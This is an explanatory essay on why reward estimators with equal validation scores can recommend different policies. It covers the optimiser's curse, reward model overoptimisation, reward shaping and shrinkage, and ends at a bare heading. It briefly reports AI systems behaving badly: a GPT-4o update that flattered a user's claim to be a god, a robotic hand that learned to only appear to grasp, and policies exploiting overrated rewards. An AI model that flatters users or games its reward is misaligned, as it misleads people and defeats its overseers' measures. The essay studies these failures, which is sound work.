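# Choosing among reward estimators that recommend different policies

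## The objective, its estimates and the policies they recommend

When people can't directly measure how good an action is, they often collect some data, fit a function that predicts the value of each action, and take the action with the highest prediction. Companies train language models this way, and analysts use the same method to pick a treatment or a price from records of past decisions. However, several functions can predict held-out data about equally well and still rank different actions highest, and optimising hard against any one of them can make the real result worse.

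The *true objective* is the quantity one wants, and it can be observed only through limited and noisy data. A *reward estimator* is a function fitted to those data to predict the true objective. A reward estimator is usually called a *reward model* when it is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action or response in each situation. Work normally starts from an existing policy, the *reference policy*, which often also produced the data.

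### A company choosing its assistant's replies

A hypothetical software company has an assistant that answers customers who cannot log in. The assistant sends a brief answer, a list of steps, or a reassuring message that apologises and says little else. The company wants customers to be able to log in and to have no further trouble a week later. Checking this takes a phone call, so the company has called only 200 customers.

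| Kind of reply | Customers called | Problem solved | Per-type estimate | Pooled estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 120 | 72 | 0.60 | 0.615 | 0.60 |
| List of steps | 70 | 49 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reassuring message | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.615 | 0.50 |

The last column shows what the company would learn if it could call many thousands of customers about each kind of reply. Without those calls, it has only two estimators. The per-type estimator calculates the success rate of each kind of reply separately. The pooled estimator comes from an analyst who thought ten calls were too few to trust. It assumes that only the presence of steps matters, so it gives brief and reassuring replies their combined success rate, 80 out of 130.

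The reference policy sends 60% brief answers, 35% lists of steps and 5% reassuring messages, and its true value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.63. The per-type estimator recommends always sending the reassuring message, while the pooled estimator recommends always sending the list of steps.

*Regret* is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy chosen. Following the per-type estimator gives the company a regret of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and leaves it with a worse policy than the one it started with. Following the pooled estimator gives it a regret of zero. The company can't compute either number, because both depend on the missing column.

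The per-type estimate is also defensible. If reassuring messages work half the time, eight or more successes in ten calls happen about 5% of the time, so a company choosing among dozens of rare replies should expect a few such lucky records. These records are the root of the *optimiser's curse*, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate.

### Fitting an estimator

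Both of the company's estimators come from regression on observed outcomes. The analyst records an outcome $y_i$ for each reply $a_i$ to a customer in situation $x_i$ (here 1 for solved, 0 for not) and looks for the function $\hat r$ that makes the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

The two estimators differ only in which functions the analyst allowed. Outcome reward models apply the same idea to language models, using responses labelled correct or incorrect as training data. Each response gets its own label, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so nobody has to compare it with another response to the same prompt.

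Many qualities of a reply have no such label. In those cases companies usually show a person two responses to one prompt and ask which is better, a judgement that people find much easier than writing a good response themselves. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

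$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores a list of steps at 1.2 and a brief answer at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the steps is 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, since only the difference enters the formula. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the choices that raters made, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

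$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r))}}\Big]$$

If the rater picked the steps, this pair adds −log 0.69 = 0.37 to the loss. If the rater picked the brief answer, it adds −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

The formula rests on assumptions that practitioners seldom state. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list them in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has a fixed true utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution gives Thurstone's older model instead.) They also note how little data reward models have. A public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models had 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model on average. A reward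 model's training set typically has one comparison per response, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each. The network has to predict scores from features of the text, and its score for a response unlike any in the data is an extrapolation.

Raters also report their own preferences, which may differ from what the company wants. Customers may well like the reassuring message. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model so sycophantic that it endorsed a user's claim to feel like both a god and a prophet. He adds that preference data can strengthen such habits when it favors supportive or confident answers over accurate ones.

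### What cross-validation estimates

An analyst who has fitted an estimator wants to know how well it predicts data it has not seen. The usual tool is k-fold cross-validation:

1. Split the n observations at random into k groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the estimator to the other k − 1 folds.
3. Predict the outcomes in the fold set aside, and record the error on each.
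4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
5. Average the n errors.

The average is the estimator's *validation score*. With k = 200, each of the company's folds holds a single customer, and one can compute the scores exactly. The mean squared error is 0.2320 for the per-type estimator and 0.2319 for the pooled one. Almost all of this error is unavoidable noise in a yes-or-no outcome. An estimator that predicts 0.645 for every reply has a slightly lower error than both, 0.2313, but gives no basis for choosing between replies.

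For linear models fitted by least squares, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. Under the usual assumption of normal noise, and for given inputs, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of that model's actual error. Margins of error are unreliable too, because each observation is used for both fitting and testing, which makes the recorded errors correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, standard intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

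Cross-validation is still useful for estimating prediction error. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff showed in 2002 that its error estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right value as data accumulate, provided the fitting method is stable. A method is stable if small changes to the training data leave its output nearly unchanged. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), reasonable methods often meet this condition.

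The validation score estimates the average prediction error on new data from the same source, not the value of the policy that the estimator will recommend. Reassuring messages make up 10 of the 200 calls, so errors about them have one twentieth of the weight in that average. But the policy that the per-type estimator recommends uses a reassuring message in every conversation. More calls drawn in the same proportions would make the validation score more precise without changing that weight.

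Reward models have the same problem in another form. Their usual validation score is accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks the way the raters did. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses can mislead, because training applies the reward model to responses written by the policy being trained. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces such a benchmark, warns that choosing the top-scoring reward model does not ensure a good policy. In its experiments, results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models.

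### From an estimator to a policy

The company can score all three kinds of reply and always send the highest-scoring one. A language model can write more responses than anyone could score, so developers search among them in other ways.

*Best-of-n* draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each one, and keeps the response with the highest score. Suppose the company does this with n = 4 and the per-type estimator. The assistant sends a reassuring message whenever at least one of its four drafts is reassuring, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19. It sends a brief answer only when all four drafts are brief, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13, and it sends the list of steps with the remaining probability of 0.68. Best-of-n changes which response is sent without changing the language model, and as n grows, the assistant gets closer to always sending what the estimator scores highest.

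How far a policy π has moved from the reference policy is something the *KL divergence* measures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy often gives responses that the old one rarely gave. Always sending the steps gives a divergence of log(1/0.35) = 1.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and always sending the reassuring message gives log(1/0.05) = 3.00. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It gives 0.64 for n = 4 and only about 6 for n = 1,000. The formula is exact when no two drafts tie, but the company's drafts often do, and summing directly for n = 4 gives 0.50.

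The other common method changes the language model's own parameters. In policy-gradient training the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

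Here x is a prompt from the training set, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 use some version of this penalty. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With the per-type estimator and β = 0.1, the company's assistant would send 31% brief answers, 50% lists of steps and 19% reassuring messages. At β = 0.05, the shares become 10%, 44% and 46%. Training only approximates these optimal policies.

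Under the KL-penalised objective, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and in the example it would raise the share of reassuring messages from 19% to 46%. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, since the purpose of optimisation is to find the good ones. That holds for taking the maximum and for best-of-n, where doubling every score doesn't change which response is chosen.

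A developer who keeps increasing n or lowering β may pass the point where the true objective stops rising and begins to fall, which is called *overoptimisation*. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of its own task. An overoptimised policy does earn higher scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect better performance on the true objective.

### Gold reward models

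To measure regret or overoptimisation, a researcher needs to know how each policy scores on the true objective. Asking people to judge every policy at every stage of training would cost too much, particularly when the differences are small. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold reward model*, and treated its scores as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold score at each step, at almost no cost.

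The design makes the true objective visible by substituting a gold model for it. This captures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a gold model gave high scores to reassuring messages, the experiment would count those messages as successes and show no harm. Gao and colleagues also caution that reward models may resemble one another. Theirs all share the GPT-3 architecture, so a small model may imitate a gold model more easily than it could imitate people. The labels also contain no disagreement between raters. Gold-model results are therefore better evidence about how methods compare than about how much regret a real deployment would incur.

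### The order of the work

The company has two estimators with the same validation score but different recommendations. It has to compare them using a measure closer to the policies they would produce, then choose one or combine them. It can then optimise cautiously, allowing for how little it knows about rarely sent replies, and it needs a rule for when to stop. Finally, it has to call new customers, whose answers weren't used to fit the estimators or choose between them, to find out how good the policy is.

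## Why equally well validated estimators can favour different policies

The per-type estimator for login replies failed because of a lucky record over ten phone calls. Two estimators can favour different policies even without such luck. Suppose the company's assistant also answers questions about bills, using five types of reply, a to e. The true value of each type is again the share of problems it solves.

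| Reply type | Share of the data | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.585 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.635 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.685 | 0.60 |
| d | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.70 |
| e | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.285 | 0.20 |

Estimator A is exact except on type e, which it ranks first although e is the worst reply. Estimator B is 0.085 too high everywhere. Estimator C swaps a and b and is otherwise exact.

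| | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0.0018 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 94% | 100% | 66% |
| Reply recommended | e | d | d |
| Regret | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A is wrong by 0.60 on 2% of the data, which gives a mean squared error of 0.02 × 0.60² = 0.0072. B is wrong by 0.085 on all of the data, which gives 0.085², also about 0.0072. (Real outcomes are yes or no, so cross-validation would add about 0.242 of unavoidable noise to each figure.) An analyst comparing these scores would therefore see a tie, but the policies differ greatly in their results. Always sending d solves 70% of billing problems, always sending e solves 20%, and the existing mix of replies solves 54.5%. A company that followed A would always send e and solve far fewer problems than it does now.

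Ranking accuracy, the usual validation score for reward models, is even less help in choosing between A and C. Among randomly drawn pairs of replies of different types, C misranks every pair of a with b, and these make up 34% of the total. A misranks only pairs that include e, which make up less than 6%. An analyst who went by accuracy would therefore choose A over C and lose 0.50. These numbers are invented, but Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that real policies optimised against reward models of similar accuracy could have quite different regret.

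### Errors that validation barely counts

As with the rare reassuring messages, errors on type e carry little weight in validation. If p(a) is the share of reply a in the data, r(a) its true value and $\hat r(a)$ its estimate, the mean squared error is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\big(\hat r(a)-r(a)\big)^2$$

Regret depends on different quantities. Write $\hat a$ for the reply with the highest estimate and $a^*$ for the reply that is truly best. Since $\hat r(\hat a)$ is at least as large as $\hat r(a^*)$, rearranging gives

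$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;\big[\hat r(\hat a)-r(\hat a)\big]-\big[\hat r(a^*)-r(a^*)\big]$$

Regret is at most the overestimate of the chosen reply minus the overestimate of the best one. The shares p(a) do not appear in this bound. For A, the bound is 0.60 − 0 = 0.60, a little above the actual regret of 0.50. For B, the two overestimates are equal and cancel, so regret is zero even though the estimate for every reply is wrong.

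A good validation score limits how wrong an estimator can be about any one reply, but the limit is loose for rare replies. If the mean squared error is M, the error on a reply with share p can be as large as √(M/p). When M = 0.0072, the error can reach 0.13 on type a and 0.60 on type e. On a reply that occurs one time in a thousand, it can reach 2.7 if scores can go above 1. There is no limit for a reply that never occurs in the data.

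A search for the highest-scoring responses finds ones that are good, overrated or both. If only a few responses are possible and the estimator scores them all accurately, the search mostly finds good ones. But a language model can produce an enormous number of different responses, nearly all of them individually rare, so there are many responses that the estimator could greatly overrate without affecting its validation score.

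The loss from choosing by an estimator instead of by true values depends on how far the policy moves from the data. Suppose the company uses best-of-n on replies drawn in the data's proportions. With n = 2, the loss is 0.014 for A and 0.012 for C. With n = 16, it is 0.13 for A and less than 0.001 for C. C confuses two common replies, which are seldom chosen from sixteen candidates. A overrates a rare reply, which appears in 4% of pairs but 28% of batches of sixteen.

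Once the company always sends e, A's mean squared error on the replies sent is 0.36, fifty times its validation score, while B's is still 0.0072. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs *distribution shift*. It usually happens because customers or markets change, but here the optimisation causes it.

### Too few observations

A's error on type e could have several sources, which need different remedies. The simplest is sampling noise. If the company calls 200 billing customers, about 80 of them will have received reply a and only about 4 reply e. The standard error of the estimated success rate is then 0.056 for a and 0.20 for e.

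More data solves this problem, but the number of calls needed depends on how the company chooses whom to call. To estimate e as precisely as a, it needs about 51 customers who received e. It can call those customers specifically, or keep calling at random and make about 2,560 calls in all.

Noise alone can make an optimised policy worse than an unoptimised one. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated a choice among three actions, in which the worst action had the most uncertain estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates, with each action's estimate correct on average, and shifted a policy towards whichever actions looked best. In 39% of the draws, the new policy did worse than choosing among the three at random. The policy gave most weight to whichever estimate had come out too high, and the worst action's estimate, being the noisiest,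 came out too high by the widest margin.

### Replies unlike any in the data

*Coverage* is how well the data represent the actions that a candidate policy would take. When it is poor, an estimator has to extrapolate, and the data can't settle how. Suppose the company describes its billing replies by two features instead of five types. In its data, every long reply contains a worked calculation and no short reply does. Short replies solve 50% of problems and long ones 70%. A linear estimator predicts

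$$\hat r = 0.50 + w_1\,[\text{has a calculation}] + w_2\,[\text{is long}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if not. Any two weights that add up to 0.20 fit these data equally well, however many calls the company makes. With $w_1$ = 0.30 and $w_2$ = −0.10, the best reply is a short one with a calculation, at 0.80. With $w_1$ = −0.10 and $w_2$ = 0.30, it is a long one without a calculation, also at 0.80. A language model can write both, and the data contain neither.

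An analyst has to break the tie, commonly by penalising large weights. Here, that gives each feature a weight of 0.10, so the long reply with a calculation scores highest, at 0.70. This recommendation happens to be cautious, because the company has seen such replies work. But it comes from the analyst's choice of penalty, and cross-validation results can neither support nor contradict it.

When the estimator is a neural network, which of the equally well validated estimators training produces depends partly on the random seed. The seed is arbitrary, but it affects the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, among other things. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on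 held-out data. Other researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and call the set of near-equal predictors a Rashomon set.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in models used for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They retrained the models with choices such as the random seed changed, then applied stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. In every area, they found models that performed similarly on ordinary held-out data but differently on the stress tests.

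They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the wrong pattern does predict the label in the data. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink predicted the label in those data, so a network trained with another seed would probably learn to use it too. Similarly, if the company's raters like reassuring messages that solve nothing, its reward models will all score those messages highly. Retraining with new seeds can reveal underspecification, but agreement among the retrained models doesn't show that they are right.

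### Ambiguities that more data would not remove

Some reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies them for several kinds of data. It treats the data source as a function f of the reward function, and the intended use as another function g. For example, f might be the reward function's ranking of all possible conversations, and g the policy that is best under that reward function. The ambiguity is harmless for the intended use if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

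The most familiar harmless error adds the same amount C(x) to every score for prompt x. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this doesn't change how well a Bradley-Terry model fits, because the model uses only differences in score. The best response to each prompt and the winner of best-of-n also stay the same. So does the KL-penalised policy, because the extra factor $e^{C(x)/\beta}$ multiplies every response's probability and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. B's error in the billing example has this form.

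The constants do matter when someone compares models or compares scores across prompts, for example to decide which conversations to pass to a human agent. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

A second harmless ambiguity arises when a task takes several steps. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′, and let rewards one step later count for a fraction γ as much. *Potential-based shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, with zero for the end of the task, and changes the reward to

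$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the sum of discounted rewards over a whole conversation, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

Suppose a customer needs a link to reset a password. Solving the problem earns 1, γ is 0.9, and the assistant needs one message to send the link and a second to finish the job, so the conversation is worth 0.9. If Φ is 0.5 in the state where the customer has the link and 0 elsewhere, the first message earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the second earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The discounted total is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Each time the assistant resends the link, it earns 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. If it resends the link forever, these losses cancel the 0.45 from the first message, and the discounted total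 is 0.

A plain bonus of 0.5 for every link looks similar but has a quite different effect. Solving the problem is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while sending links forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the best policy under this reward never solves anything.

People make this kind of mistake easily. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to write a reward function for a small grid game in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward function departed significantly from the task.

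Even a reward function with the right best policy can give poor results in training, because real algorithms often don't reach that policy. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions for the same game, training agents with different algorithms, learning rates and discount factors. They ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did at the real task, and the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for training a language model depended on which model they started from. Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can therefore still affect the policy a developer ends up with.

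Other ambiguities change which policy is best. Suppose every rater prefers a solved problem to a partly solved one, and a partly solved one to an unsolved one. Values of 1, 0.4 and 0 fit these answers, but so do 1, 0.8 and 0, and more unanimous answers would only confirm the order. The assistant can send a risky reply that solves the problem 60% of the time and otherwise leaves it unsolved, or a safe reply that always partly solves it. The risky reply is better under the first set of values, with an expected value of 0.6 against 0.4, while the safe reply is better under the second, at 0.8 against 0.6.

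Disagreement among raters would help show how much the values differ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 60% of raters would prefer the partly solved problem to the unsolved one if the values differ by 0.4, and 69% would if they differ by 0.8. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons therefore identify more than noiseless ones do, but that this depends heavily on raters making errors in exactly the way the model assumes. If raters are more consistent than the model assumes, it will overestimate the difference in value.

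The environment can also change after the data are collected. Suppose half of the company's emailed links arrive and half end up in spam folders, and the company has learned only that emailing a link is worth 0.5 on average. A reward of 1 for an email that arrives and 0 for one that goes to spam fits that fact, but so does the absurd reverse, with 0 for an email that arrives and 1 for one that goes to spam. A phone call is worth 0.6, so calling is better under both reward functions. Then the company repairs its mail server and 90% of links arrive. Emailing is now worth 0.9 under the sensible reward function, which makes it better than calling, but it is worth only 0.1 under the absurd one, so calling is still better there.

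Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we can learn only the average value of each action from the data, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give actions any values wherever the environment's behaviour has changed. The result requires rewards that depend on what happens after the action. In this example, letting raters compare a delivered email with a lost one would remove the ambiguity.

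Skalse and colleagues find that, if the environment stays the same, most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy, with noiseless comparisons as the notable exception. But they assume unlimited data and raters who behave as modelled. A language model developer has finite data, covering a tiny part of what the model could write. When two reward models disagree about the best response to a prompt, noise and poor coverage are therefore more likely explanations than anything on this list.

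### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Researchers can measure how much randomness in training matters by repeating the training and changing only the seed. Eisenstein and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale, pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with a different seed for each model. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, the reward models ranked 71.4% of held-out pairs of Reddit summaries correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. For dialogue replies, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

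Despite these near-identical scores, when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, at every model size and for both summaries and dialogue. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models still had a good deal in common. A different choice also may not matter if both responses are good.

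The scores are stronger evidence of a problem. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the responses a model scored highest significantly lower scores than the model itself did. Models from the same pretraining run gave those responses much higher scores than models from other runs did, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors. The gap remained in larger models.

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much reward models agreed while a policy trained against one of them. Every 2,000 steps, the policy wrote five summaries for each prompt, and the researchers compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, as one would expect if optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the preference data don't cover. When two reward models rank the same summaries differently, at least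 one must be wrong, though the experiment doesn't show which.

Banerjee and colleagues reported a similar disagreement in 2025, but their evidence is weaker. They trained one reward model with 2 billion parameters, froze everything except its final scoring layer, and trained ten versions of that layer in parallel on the same preference data. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4. Much of that variance could be harmless, because each layer can add its own constant to the scores for each prompt. These constants cancel in the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, but that difference also varied substantially across the layers.

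Because the differences between the layers' scores vary, constants can't be the whole explanation, but scale still could be. If one layer's scores were twice another's, the differences would vary even though both layers ranked every response the same way. Nine of the ten layers also trained for only half a pass through the data, so part of the variation may be left over from their random starting values. However, layers that share a frozen network have much less room to differ than separately trained models, so the study may also miss disagreement that a developer would encounter in practice.

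Neither study compares the reward models with a true objective. An older experiment does, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true objective. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report it in the appendix of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same 46,000 prompts, with labels from the gold model and no added noise. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They optimised against each model separately by selecting the response it scored highest from up to 12,500, and recorded how the gold score changed as the number of responses grew.

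The five validation losses differed only slightly. The reward model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Results from five small models can't show that validation loss is useless, and a much larger gap in loss might well have correctly indicated which model was better. But the gaps here were the size that changing the seed produces, and a developer who had trained only one of the five could not have told from its loss whether the gold score would keep rising or start to fall.

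## Why the policy that scores highest is overrated

The optimiser's curse affects even estimators that are right on average about every option. Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on why projects picked on an analyst's advice so often disappoint.

### Unbiased estimates, biased winner

The proof starts from the inequality that limited regret in the billing example. Rearranged, it gives a lower limit on how much the estimator overrates the chosen reply $\hat a$:

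$$\hat r(\hat a)-r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\big[r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\big]+\big[\hat r(a^*)-r(a^*)\big]$$

Now suppose that every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero over all the datasets the company might have collected. The best reply $a^*$ is the same in every dataset, so the last bracket averages zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat r(\hat a)-r(\hat a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

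On average, the chosen reply $\hat a$ is overrated by at least the expected regret. The same cancellation doesn't work for $\hat a$, because the choice depends on the data. A reply is more likely to be chosen in the datasets where its estimate is too high.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. The highest estimate is negative only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value is disappointed by 0.85 on average. Their regret is zero, because no other option was better.

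The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the best option is chosen 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original 2006 paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which made the effect seem to shrink faster than it does.

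A policy makes a choice in every situation, and the errors in its estimated rewards don't cancel, even over thousands of customers. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), using a decision tree in which someone picks the better-looking of two options at each branch and then averages the winning estimates. The winning estimate at each branch is too high on average. If the two options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the average overestimate is 0.56σ, however many branches there are. Gelman adds that the decisions themselves may still be good. When all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

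### More options, more overestimation

With more options to choose from, the largest error is likely to be larger. For normal errors one can work out how quickly it grows. Let $e_1,\dots,e_K$ be the errors on K options, each normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number s,

$$e^{\,s\,\mathbb E[\max_i e_i]}\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[e^{\,s\max_i e_i}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb E\big[e^{\,s e_i}\big]=K e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$$

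The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of K positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives an upper limit of (log K)/s + sσ²/2, which is smallest when s = √(2 log K)/σ:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i e_i\big]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$$

When the errors are independent and the options equally good, the average excess approaches this limit as K grows. It is 2.0 standard deviations for 30 options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The excess therefore grows fastest over the first few options, and going from a thousand to a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations.

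Errors shared by all the options reduce the excess because they raise or lower every estimate together. If half of each error's variance is shared, the excess falls by 29%. An analyst who treats such errors as independent will correct too much.

Analysts often search over estimators as well as policies. If an analyst uses one estimator to choose among 100 equally good policies, the winner's predicted reward is too high by 2.5 standard deviations on average. If the analyst instead reports the highest prediction from ten estimators with independent errors, the search covers 1,000 estimates and the average overstatement rises to 3.2 standard deviations. The increase would be smaller for real estimators fitted to the same data, because their errors are correlated.

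Trying several estimators can also change the decision. In the billing example, estimator A predicts 0.80 for the policy it recommends, and B predicts 0.785 for its own. Anyone who chose the policy with the higher prediction would get A's, which is worth 0.20, instead of B's, which is worth 0.70.

The same effect can occur in validation scores when an analyst tries many settings and reports the best score. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) describes an experiment by Varma and Simon on an artificial problem where the classifier's actual error was 50%. The best setting they tried had an estimated error of 41.7%.

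### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values that one holds before seeing the estimates. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate for option i has an independent normal error with variance σᵢ². Bayes' rule then gives a revised estimate, the posterior mean:

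$$\tilde r_i=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,\big(\hat r_i-m\big)$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards m and pulls noisy estimates hardest. If the prior is correct, the posterior mean is the average true value of all options that would produce the same data. The option with the highest posterior mean is therefore as good as estimated, on average, because the posterior mean already takes into account the data that determined the choice.

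If every estimate is equally noisy, the fraction is the same for all of them and their order doesn't change. With τ = σ = 1 and m = 0, estimates of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 become 0.6, 0.25 and −0.15. The analyst chooses the same policy but has a more realistic estimate of its reward.

When estimates are unequally noisy, shrinking them toward the prior mean can reverse their order. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, one policy has an estimate of 2.0 with an error standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimate of 1.0 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Shrinkage multiplies the first estimate by 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the second by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which gives 0.4 and 0.8.

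Smith and Winkler don't say whether shrinkage leads to better choices as well as better estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) addresses this with a short argument. Given the data, the expected true value of any option is its posterior mean. Always choosing the option with the highest posterior mean therefore does at least as well on average as any other rule using the same data, including choosing the highest raw estimate. This argument also requires a correct prior.

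### Where the prior comes from

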